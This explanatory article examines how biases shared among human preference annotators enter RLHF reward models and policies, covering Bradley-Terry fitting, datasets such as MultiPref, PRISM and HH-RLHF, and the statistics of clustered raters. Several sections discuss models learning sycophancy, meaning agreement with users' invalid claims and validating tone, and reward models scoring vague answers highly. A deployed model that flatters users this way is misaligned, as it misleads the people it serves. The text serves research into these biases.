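# How shared annotator biases pass through RLHF, from preference labels to model behaviour

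## How do preference labels become model behaviour?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that this network scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF in 2022 to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and the method remains a standard part of turning a raw text predictor into an assistant.

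RLHF relies on averaging over many labels. Individual annotators' carelessness and unusual preferences cancel out if they point in different directions. But if many annotators share a bias, such as favouring longer or flattering answers, a larger dataset only captures that bias more precisely, and training can pass it on to the model.

### The three stages

A language model fresh from pretraining merely continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completed a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name and then drifted into Florida's governor, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers therefore first teach the model to answer questions by training it on worked examples. RLHF starts from the resulting model, known as the reference policy. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term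 for whatever chooses the actions. Here it means the language model in training.)

The first stage of RLHF proper is collecting preference labels. A preference label records which of two responses, $y$ and $y'$, an annotator chose for a prompt $x$. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each answer to a binary choice before training. The label only compares the two responses, so when both are wrong, the annotator still picks the less bad one.

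These labels cannot train the policy by themselves, because during training it will write new responses that no annotator has compared. So in the second stage developers fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score, $r(x,y)$, for any response. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that also serves to rank sports teams, links scores to choices:

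$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The log-odds of preferring $y$, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, equal the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to about 73% if the reward for $y$ is higher by 1, and about 88% if it is higher by 2. Adding ten to every reward would not change any prediction, because the probabilities depend only on differences between rewards.

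Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labels, $y_c$ the response the annotator chose, $y_r$ the one the annotator rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the set. A pair in which the chosen response leads by 2 adds a loss of only 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the scores accordingly.

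*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that a sports team plays many matches, whereas a given response typically appears in only one comparison. The network therefore has too little data to estimate each response's score separately and has to predict scores from features that recur across responses. This makes it useful on new text, but it also means that thousands of labels, each about a different pair, can together lead it to give higher scores to a warm or confident tone in general.

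In the third stage the developers optimise the policy, written $\pi$, against the reward model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses the policy writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies match and large when the policy often writes things the reference policy almost never would. Without the penalty, training would push the policy towards any text that scores well, including text unlike anything the annotators saw, where the scores are unreliable.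 The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. Lambert writes this weight as $\beta$, while *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses $\beta$ for its inverse.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) merges the last two stages by treating $\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ as the reward and putting it into the Bradley-Terry loss. The policy then learns from the labels without a separate reward model, but it still fits the same choices under the same assumption about how people make them.

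According to Lambert, InstructGPT's training used roughly 10,000 worked examples, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the optimisation stage. Current recipes use many more rounds of training and combine RLHF with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. Annotators' biases have no obvious way to affect a reward that comes from a proof checker. They matter for style, tone and other qualities that developers find hard to write down as a rule, which is where RLHF is still mostly used.

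### What a 53:47 split can mean

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 comparisons between two equally good responses, one of which is more validating, meaning that it does more to affirm the user's feelings. Annotators chose the more validating response 530 times.

A 53:47 split in 1,000 preference labels between evenly matched responses may reflect only random error. Annotators misclick, hurry and guess, and 1,000 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. Random error favours neither response on average, so 10,000 independent labels would almost never produce a 53:47 split by chance alone.

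Split labels may also reflect real differences between people. If 53% of them find comfort more useful than plain information and 47% do not, the split accurately describes the population, even though a single reward score serves the minority badly. Annotators may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) observes that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each can be perfectly consistent while measuring something different. Clearer instructions would resolve this kind of disagreement, but not a real difference in values.

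The remaining possibility is a shared bias, a lean in the same direction across annotators and away from the judgement the developer wanted the labels to record. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through a case with these numbers. Unbiased annotators would split 50:50. But a fifth of the labels come from people working under conditions (prolonged distress, in their hypothesis) that add 15 percentage points to the chance of choosing the favoured response, here the validating one. The dataset as a whole then shows

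$$0.8 \times 0.50 \;+\; 0.2 \times 0.65 \;=\; 0.53$$

The validating response is chosen in 400 of the 800 ordinary labels and 130 of the 200 affected ones. Its overall share is therefore 53% instead of 50%, a shift of 3 points, which is the affected fraction (20%) times the size of the push (15 points). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these figures for illustration and stress that nobody has yet shown such a shift in real preference data. The same calculation applies to any cause that pushes a known share of labels in one direction.

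Collecting more labels helps rule out random error, but it doesn't help distinguish a shared bias from a real difference in values. Both can produce the same 53:47 split between two responses at any sample size, and the loss function uses only the annotators' choices.

Sun and colleagues spell out how the Bradley-Terry model allows for annotators' personal biases. Each response has a fixed true utility, and each annotator adds a private bias to it. The difference between an annotator's biases towards the two responses is an independent draw from one bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. If annotators' biases have a common component, the centre shifts away from zero. The formula has no term for this shift, so the fitted rewards include it as if it were quality.

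Ghafouri and colleagues have some evidence of how far real labels depart from the idealised picture. They examined two datasets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms, for annotators who judged equivalent items inconsistently, and found that the inconsistency was systematic and directional. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. That is a large effect for something developers usually treat as noise, but it is weaker evidence of a shared bias than it may seem. Random answers on a bounded scale pull the mean towards the middle even when annotators share no bias, and dropping annotators can also change the mix of opinions in the pool.

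### Bias relative to what?

Calling the extra 3 points bias assumes that 50:50 was the right answer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers have rarely been clear about who decides this, and separates three roles an annotator might have. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority themselves, as a representative sample of the public whose choice settles the matter.

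Whether a shared preference counts as a bias depends on the annotators' role. If they are there to extend the designers' judgement, and the designers rank accuracy above comfort, a taste for validation is a bias even if most of the public shares it. If the labels are a poll of the public, that taste is what the developer set out to measure, and filtering it out would introduce a bias. Bias is harder to judge when the annotators are treated as the authority, because there is no outside standard to compare their labels with. A critic would have to argue that the annotators would not stand by choices made in distress.

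The roles can be hard to tell apart in practice, as they were with InstructGPT. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, which is a clear case of extension. Yet Coyne notes that their instructions asked labellers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose standards to use. Some labellers may have tried to guess company policy while others relied on their own views. The running example avoids this problem by assuming that the two responses are equally good by whatever standard the developer has adopted.

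### Who gives the labels

OpenAI and Anthropic recruited their early labellers in nearly opposite ways. For InstructGPT, OpenAI scored applicants on how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75%, and answered labellers' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic, in work also published in 2022, did not filter on agreement. Coyne recounts that it chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and hoped that a diverse crowd would make up for lighter quality control.

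Labelling has since become a contracting industry. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth around $500,000. The buyer and the vendor agree on a detailed instruction document, and the labels arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer uses the first batches to correct the vendor's work and discards more of their labels than of later ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, confirms that the company engages workers through outside "data work platforms" for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports on a risk assessment that Anthropic released in August. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to the company's human feedback platforms and generated about 133 million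 exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. Those exchanges include open-ended conversation and deliberate attempts to break the model, so the number of preference labels among them is unknown.

Language models now supply many preference labels because they are far cheaper than human annotators, and academic comparisons find that their labels work about as well. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that the mix of human and machine labels they use is not public.

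Regulation has so far done little to change that. A California law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic listed human evaluators only as a broad category, and the trade outlet PYMNTS found no named datasets or sources in them. Outsiders therefore cannot use the filings to sort a model's labels by vendor, region or working conditions, as they would need to do to look for the affected fifth in the example.

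## What leads annotators to lean the same way?

Every preference label mixes a judgement of quality with whatever else swayed the annotator. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, separate the two with a small extension of the Bradley-Terry model. Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list, and let $f(y)$ be 1 for a response with the feature and 0 for one without it. Annotator $k$ then prefers $y$ to $y'$ with log-odds

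$$\log\frac{P_k}{1-P_k} \;=\; \underbrace{q(x,y)-q(x,y')}_{\text{quality difference}} \;+\; (b+u_k)\,\big(f(y)-f(y')\big)$$

Here $q$ is quality by the developer's standard. The common lean $b$ is the feature's average pull in the population the annotators come from. The personal lean $u_k$ is annotator $k$'s deviation from that average. When both responses have the feature, or neither does, the last term is zero and the leans have no effect.

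Now let $m$ annotators compare two equally good responses, only one of which has the feature. Their average log-odds are

$$b + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} u_k$$

Personal leans centre on zero. If their standard deviation is $s$ and they are independent, their average has a standard deviation of only $s/\sqrt{m}$. In one experiment Ferrara and colleagues simulated 60 annotators with a common lean of about 1 and personal leans with a standard deviation of 0.8. The average personal lean in such a pool is typically around 0.1, and in a pool of 6,000 it would be around 0.01. The common lean stays at 1 however large the pool grows, and an annotator with that lean and no personal one picks the response with the feature 73% of the time. (The cancellation is slightly less tidy for votes than for log-odds. The feature would win about 71% of all votes in this pool, because annotators who already lean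 strongly towards it have few further votes to add.)

The common lean is an average across annotators, so it can exist even when most of them have no lean. In the running example, four fifths of the annotators have no lean towards the validating response, and the affected fifth choose it 65% of the time, a lean of 0.62 in log-odds. The common lean is therefore about 0.12, even though no individual annotator has a lean of that size. Anything that moves the average can produce a common lean, including the text of the responses, the task, the choice of annotators and their working conditions.

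### Length, formatting and confidence

Length is the easiest feature to measure, and some of the largest recorded leans concern it. Ferrara and colleagues examined MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 crowd workers and experts judged 10,461 pairs of responses, with four people judging each pair. They counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other response. Long responses won with log-odds of 0.99, or about 73% of the time. Responses formatted with Markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points, won with log-odds of 0.98. Long responses often contain Markdown, so the two results may partly reflect the same lean.

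Both figures count every win for a longer answer as bias, although the answer may have won because it was more complete. Ferrara and colleagues also estimated the lean towards length while training a language model on the labels, which allowed some of the wins to count as quality, and the estimate fell to between 0.69 and 0.81. That range is probably closer to the truth, but the labels alone do not show how many wins were due to length and how many to quality.

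Annotators' shared leanings are much weaker in other data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports only a weak link between a response's length and its chance of being chosen, and a slight lean towards a positive, supportive tone. The 73% from MultiPref therefore doesn't apply to preference data in general.

Reward model scores also don't reliably show what people prefer. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), researchers altered one feature of a response at a time and collected majority votes from people on 100 comparisons for each of four features: structure, jargon, length and sycophancy. They tested vagueness separately, with annotators who knew the subject. In one example, most annotators chose an answer with specific technical details, while the reward models scored a vague list of broad headings higher. A reward model's bias toward vague answers may therefore come from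 something other than its annotators' preferences.

Evidence of annotator bias is stronger for confident tone than for length, because factual errors can be checked independently of what annotators prefer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used different instructions to make a model write more or less assertively, then had crowdworkers mark errors in its answers. The crowdworkers missed factual errors and inconsistencies throughout, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in hesitant ones. Hesitant instructions also raised the model's refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the comparison excludes refusals. Assertiveness had no significant effect on how people judged relevance, formatting or contradictions. Marking errors is a more specific task than choosing a preferred answer, but annotators who overlook a mistake in a confident answer can hardly count it against that answer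 when they choose.

### Interfaces and wording

The task itself can also push many annotators the same way, because they all use the same screen and read the same instructions. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare answers from two models, lists several possible biases of this kind but does not measure them. Annotators may give more weight to the opening of a response than to the rest. They may also see a model that generates text quickly as more reliable, even though the site displays both answers together once they are ready.

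Ghafouri and colleagues measured the effect of wording using two datasets that let them compare different judgements by the same person. In PRISM, people score replies from language models. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rate how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers found pairs of near-identical or similar items that one person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

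In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) were inconsistent. The rate was 55% in an appendix check that used the same similarity threshold on a far larger pool of pairs. One annotator saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100, a spread that is hard to explain as a preference.

In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent, but this overstates the problem. Four of the seven pairs of prompts differ in ways that ought to affect the rating, such as the age of the child the user wants to deceive. The appendix's classification implies that in about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies, the annotator gave the more harmful prompt the higher score, as the researchers expected.

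The other three pairs are more informative, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged the two prompts in each to be the same request in different words. One pair asked how to find weaknesses in closed-source software. For 22% of annotators the two scores were more than 30 points apart, yet the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3. The wording moved people in opposite directions and the movements cancelled. Another pair asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. A similar share of annotators, 24%, gave scores more than 30 points apart, but this time the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The wording had moved the pool as a whole by 15 points, which is what a common lean looks like. (A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the higher-rated version speaks of rapidly increasing reactivity while ignoring alarms. Some annotators may have had good reason to find it worse.)

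For their best-known result Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For every annotator and every theme in which that person had rated at least five prompts, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of the same annotator's ratings in random sets of equal size}}$$

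An inconsistency value near 1 means that an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Across all annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was -0.65. If the pool is split evenly, dropping the less consistent annotators would raise the overall average by about half of the 13-point gap, although the abstract presents the whole gap as the shift that filtering produces.

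The flipped majority verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. The appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when the five come only from the more consistent half of annotators and 11 when they come only from the less consistent half, so it is unclear what the reported 18.6% counts. Some flips would also occur between two random halves of the pool, since a prompt with an average rating near 50 can get either verdict.

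The less consistent annotators were also much more lenient, which is more interesting than the flips because harmless noise would be unlikely to produce such a gap. Random answers pull averages towards the middle of the scale, but the measure itself may also be partly responsible. Prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are. An annotator who rates every self-harm prompt 95 will count as consistent and have a high average. One who rates a worried question lower than a request for methods will count as less consistent and have a lower average, but is arguably doing the better job. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on filtered and unfiltered labels, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

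### Background and political views

People's backgrounds give them different leans, and whether these cancel out depends on whom the developer recruits. The leans can largely offset each other if half the annotators favour one side of a political question and half the other, but if a vendor hires mainly from one group, that group's lean becomes the dataset's lean.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence from related kinds of annotation. Sap and colleagues found that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which language they label as toxic. Santy and colleagues found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Neither result measures how far preference labels lean. Measuring that requires knowing who gave each label and having responses that differ in a way associated with social groups. Ferrara and colleagues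 know of no public preference dataset that both identifies its annotators and codes responses by race or gender. They call language variety, which would include dialect, a natural next test.

The researchers instead built a dataset by adding signatures to responses, using first names that readers associate with a gender and a race, and had simulated annotators vote. The simulation can't show what real people prefer, but it shows how the votes of opposing groups combine. On race, two groups of 20 annotators leaned one way and a third group of 20 leaned the other. The average lean was 1.13 in log-odds, which would give the favoured names about 76% of the votes between otherwise identical responses. They received 67%, or log-odds of 0.70, because strong leans in the majority added few extra votes while the opposing group took many away. Votes from a divided pool can therefore understate the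 average lean without hiding it completely.

Background seems to be a poor predictor of how consistently someone judges. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict annotators' inconsistency in PluriHarms from race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion and psychological traits, but these explained almost none of it, so a developer could not use them to screen out inconsistent annotators. Background could still affect which way people lean, since two groups can be equally consistent and disagree about everything.

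### Working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that sustained strain at work changes what annotators reward. This shared bias could affect the same person on some days and not others. People often use their current feelings as a cue when they judge quality, and distressed people seek closeness and reassurance. Annotators under strain might therefore favour responses that acknowledge emotion at once, validate it unconditionally, mirror it and delay practical advice.

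The strain could reach preference labels by two routes. Workers may rotate between labelling violent or abusive material and comparing chatbot responses for the same vendor. Or the comparisons themselves may be distressing, for instance when the prompts concern self-harm. Either way, colleagues with the same schedule and workload would be affected together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive five predictions:

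1. The longer annotators' exposure to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditionally validating responses.
2. Models trained on affected labels show the validating style most on prompts about trauma, loneliness or loss, and least on neutral questions.
3. Models whose annotators worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and behave similarly on neutral ones.
4. On prompts from distressed users, affected models offer more validation relative to redirection than models trained under standard conditions.
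5. Where a model could either refuse or offer support, as when a user mentions suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards support and away from stock refusals.

Only the first prediction is about annotators, and testing it requires records that AI companies keep private. Even a clear trend could have another cause, because annotators who have worked longer may also have moved to different tasks. The other four predictions are about finished models, whose behaviour could have many other explanations. For example, a company may want its chatbot to be especially warm to people in distress, and may instruct it to be. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge this, and see the second prediction mainly as a way to distinguish their pattern from a general increase in warmth.

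We have no direct evidence yet of strain among preference annotators. The available evidence comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where researchers and journalists have documented repeated exposure to abusive material, high daily volumes, insecure contracts and little psychological support. This makes strain plausible among people who compare chatbot responses, but it doesn't establish how common strain is or whether it changes their choices in the predicted direction. Strain could just as well make people hurry and pick the shorter answer.

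A planned pilot will not settle this either. It would compare three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model, to check whether the proposed measures of validating style are reliable. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for new comparisons at the DPO stage, so a change in style between versions could not be traced to tired or distressed people. Timestamped labels with annotator identities would be informative. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the hypothesis loses support if annotators' choices stay stable within sessions and over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions. Any large labelling vendor could probably run that check in a week.

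### Labelling answers to one's own prompts

Sometimes the person who labels the responses also wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this strengthens the preference for agreement. Any annotator may choose an agreeable response because it seems kinder to the user, but one who shares the user's mistake may also choose it because it seems correct. Someone who writes a prompt containing a misconception usually holds that misconception, whereas an independent annotator may not. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect labels from prompt writers to produce more sycophantic reward models and policies, though they do not test this.

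In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compare three sets of human labels indirectly, using a language model to grade how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The first set comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers in their own conversations. For the second, HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. The third, Community Alignment, recruited annotators in five countries to capture a range of values. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the chosen response was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

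| Type of claim by the user | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | -2.3 |

The overall gaps are small partly because the two responses in many pairs were equally agreeable. Among the remaining pairs, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and 52% in Community Alignment. Annotators favoured agreeable responses in these datasets less strongly than they favoured longer ones in MultiPref.

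The bottom row fits the conjecture only in part. Voters judging answers to their own prompts strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it. But HH-RLHF also put its annotators in the user's position, and its gap on those claims was only 3.4 points, so the user's role cannot be the whole explanation. The datasets also differ in their annotators, topics, models and instructions. A proper test would show the same pairs of responses to the person who wrote the prompt and to someone else, and compare their choices when the writer is wrong. It would be cheap to run, and if the researchers also asked both people what they believed, they could measure how much of the effect comes from sharing the mistake.

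### When a lean is a legitimate preference

One could reply to much of this evidence that the annotators were right. People may like longer answers because they contain more, headings because they help, and agreement because the user's claim was true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found some support for this. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, annotators favoured agreement more for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, and labels that reward a model for agreeing with a correct statement are not faulty.

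The reply also has a mathematical basis, because adding some amount $c$ to the quality of every response with the feature and subtracting $c$ from the common lean leaves every annotator's log-odds unchanged. Ferrara and colleagues prove that we can infer from labels how annotators' leans differ, if the comparisons they judged overlap enough, but not the size of their common lean. They call choosing that size "a normative decision". So the 0.99 for length in MultiPref could in principle be all bias, all quality or any mixture of the two.

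The objection is much weaker where the labels can be checked against an independent standard. Missing more factual errors in confident prose is a mistake whatever annotators are meant to do. Favouring agreement with a moral claim is harder to defend when the claim is invalid, and Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement by a wider margin with invalid claims than with valid ones, although a language model decided which claims were invalid. Length and formatting have no comparable standard, so to call a preference about length a bias, a developer has to say how long a good answer should be.

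A preference can also be sound in the comparisons annotators judged but cause problems elsewhere. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that when a dataset is full of valid claims, annotators may rightly prefer responses that agree with those claims, and the model may still learn to associate agreement in general with reward. The bias then appears only when a user says something false.

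## How much independent evidence do correlated raters provide?

A company that wants 1,000 annotators usually hires them through a few vendors, each of which trains its own staff and passes on its own interpretation of the instructions. Two annotators from the same vendor may therefore make more similar choices than two unconnected people would, in which case their labels together contain less information. Survey statisticians had the same problem when they interviewed many people in each of a few villages, and their correction applies unchanged to preference labels.

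### The design effect

Suppose each of $N$ annotators gives one label on a pair like the one in the running example, where two responses are equally good but one is more validating. A label is 1 if it favours the more validating response and 0 otherwise, so the average is that response's share of the labels. If $p$ is the probability that a label is 1, each label has variance $v = p(1-p)$, which is close to 0.25 when $p$ is near one half. The annotators work in $K$ clusters of $n$ people. Labels from different clusters are independent, while any two labels from the same cluster have correlation $\rho$ (the intraclass correlation) and therefore covariance $\rho v$.

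The variance of a sum equals all the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. The $N$ labels contribute $Nv$. Each annotator has $n-1$ colleagues, so there are $N(n-1)$ ordered pairs of colleagues, which contribute $N(n-1)\rho v$. Pairs from different clusters contribute nothing. Dividing the total by $N^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{share}) \;=\; \frac{Nv + N(n-1)\rho v}{N^2} \;=\; \frac{v}{N}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

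With $\rho = 0$ this is $v/N$, the usual result for independent labels. The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing $N$ by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent labels that would give the same precision.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through a case with 1,000 annotators, clusters of 200 and a $\rho$ of 0.1, all chosen for illustration. The correlation between any two colleagues is weak, but each annotator has 199 colleagues, so the design effect is $1 + 199 \times 0.1 = 20.9$, and the 1,000 labels are worth about 48 independent ones. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured share and its expected value, grows from 1.6 percentage points to 7.2. The running example's 53% would be almost two standard errors above an even split if the labels were independent, but with this correlation it is less than half a standard error above, and another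 five vendors could easily have produced 47%.

### The ceiling on effective sample size

Hiring more people at the same vendors barely helps. The effective sample size is

$$N_{\text{eff}} \;=\; \frac{Kn}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

and as $n$ grows it approaches $K/\rho$. For five clusters and a $\rho$ of 0.1 the ceiling is 50. The original 1,000 annotators already provide 48, doubling the staff raises that to 49, and a million annotators would still be worth fewer than 50. Splitting the variance into two parts shows why:

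$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{share}) \;=\; \frac{\rho v}{K} \;+\; \frac{(1-\rho)\,v}{N}$$

The first part comes from differences between clusters, and only adding clusters can reduce it. Spreading the same 1,000 annotators over 50 clusters of 20 would lower the standard error to 2.7 points, provided the clusters are separate. Fifty small vendors that share a training course and quality targets may behave like one large vendor.

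The value $\rho = 0.1$ is a strong assumption. It means that the share of annotators choosing the validating response varies between clusters with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\rho v}$, or about 16 points, so one vendor's annotators might choose it 40% of the time and another's 65%. That seems like a lot for a mild preference between two equally good answers. At $\rho = 0.01$, vendors would typically differ from the average by 5 points. Even then, clusters of 200 would triple the variance, so 1,000 labels would provide only as much evidence as about 334 independent ones.

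Calculations of how many human judgements an evaluation needs usually assume that the judgements are independent. Lee (2026) therefore describes such figures as best-case limits in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*

### Repeated labels and unequal vendors

So far each annotator has given one label. Real annotators give hundreds, and two labels from one person are likely to have more in common than labels from two colleagues. If each annotator gives $m$ labels, and $\rho_{\text{self}}$ is the correlation between two labels from the same person, the design effect becomes

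$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho_{\text{self}} + m(n-1)\,\rho$$

The middle term accounts for an annotator's other labels, and the last term accounts for all the labels from colleagues. If each of the 1,000 annotators in the milder case above ($\rho = 0.01$) gives 100 labels, and $\rho_{\text{self}}$ is 0.15, the design effect is about 215. The 100,000 labels then provide as much evidence as about 465 independent labels. Collecting 100 times as many labels has increased the effective sample size by less than 50%, and the upper limit is still $K/\rho$, which is 500 here.

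Ignoring which annotator gave which rating can make chance differences look real. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, simulated ratings of equally good summarisation systems, using differences between annotators that they had estimated from real ratings. Standard significance tests that ignored these differences found false differences between systems up to eight times as often as they should have, and the problem was worse with fewer annotators. Readers often can't check for this problem, because only 26 of the 95 human evaluations in their survey fully described how the work was divided among annotators.

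Vendors also differ in size. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, uses a classical adjustment that replaces $n$ with a size-weighted average, $\sum_j n_j^2 / \sum_j n_j$, where $n_j$ is the size of cluster $j$. If one vendor supplies 600 of the 1,000 annotators and four others supply 100 each, this average is 400, while the plain average is 200. With a $\rho$ of 0.1, using 400 instead of 200 lowers the effective sample size from 48 to 24. The large vendor's habits dominate the dataset, and the four small vendors can do little to offset them.

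Effective sample size also depends on the quantity being estimated. Noonan scored about 1,000 rows of text, drawn as whole documents. The rows were worth about 217 independent ones for estimating the median score, but 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. Preference labels could likewise be nearly independent on factual accuracy and strongly clustered on emotional tone. A $\rho$ measured across all choices would not show this difference, so anyone studying a bias towards validation has to measure $\rho$ for validation.

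### How correlation differs from bias

Correlation between raters makes a dataset less precise, but it does not change the expected label shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show this by varying the correlation $\rho$ while shifting a fifth of the labels by 15 points. As $\rho$ rises from 0 to 0.2, the effective sample size drops from 1,000 to 25, but the expected shift stays at 3 points. This is because the expected value of an average depends only on the expected values of the labels.

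The expected shift is an average over many hypothetical datasets, but a developer trains on only one. Suppose that each of five equally large vendors independently has a one-in-five chance of working its staff under conditions that add 15 points. Each affected vendor then shifts the whole dataset by 3 points. The expected shift is 3 points, but there is a 33% chance of no shift, a 41% chance of 3 points, a 20% chance of 6 points and a 6% chance of 9 or more. Once the developer has signed the contracts, any shift acts as a bias in that dataset, and collecting more labels from the same vendors reduces random error without removing the bias.

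Whether such differences are error or part of the result depends on the claim. *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a 2026 tutorial on using language models to rate second-language learners' replies, makes this distinction for a panel of three models. If a researcher wants to know only how those three models rate the replies, differences between models do not count as error, so the ratings look more reliable. That higher reliability does not apply to a claim about how any capable model would rate them. RLHF developers usually want the broader claim, since they hope to learn which responses are good rather than which ones five particular vendors prefer.

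Finally, $\rho$ says nothing about a lean that every cluster shares. Let $c_j$ be cluster $j$'s deviation from the common lean $b$, and $u_k$ annotator $k$'s deviation from their cluster. For equally good responses, the average log-odds are

$$b \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} c_j \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} u_k$$

The intraclass correlation reflects how much the $c_j$ vary. The common lean is a constant and adds nothing to that variation.

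In the vendor example, if strain affects whole vendors, with a one-in-five chance for each, $\rho$ is about 0.014 and the 1,000 labels are worth about 260 independent ones. If instead each annotator has a one-in-five chance of working under strain, whichever vendor employs them, every vendor's expected share is 53%, $\rho$ is zero, and all 1,000 labels count as independent. The expected shift is 3 points in both cases. A low intraclass correlation or a large effective sample size therefore does not show that labels are unbiased. If all vendors use an interface that favours confident answers, their annotators can share that bias without any vendor standing out.

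### Agreement about quality and agreement in error

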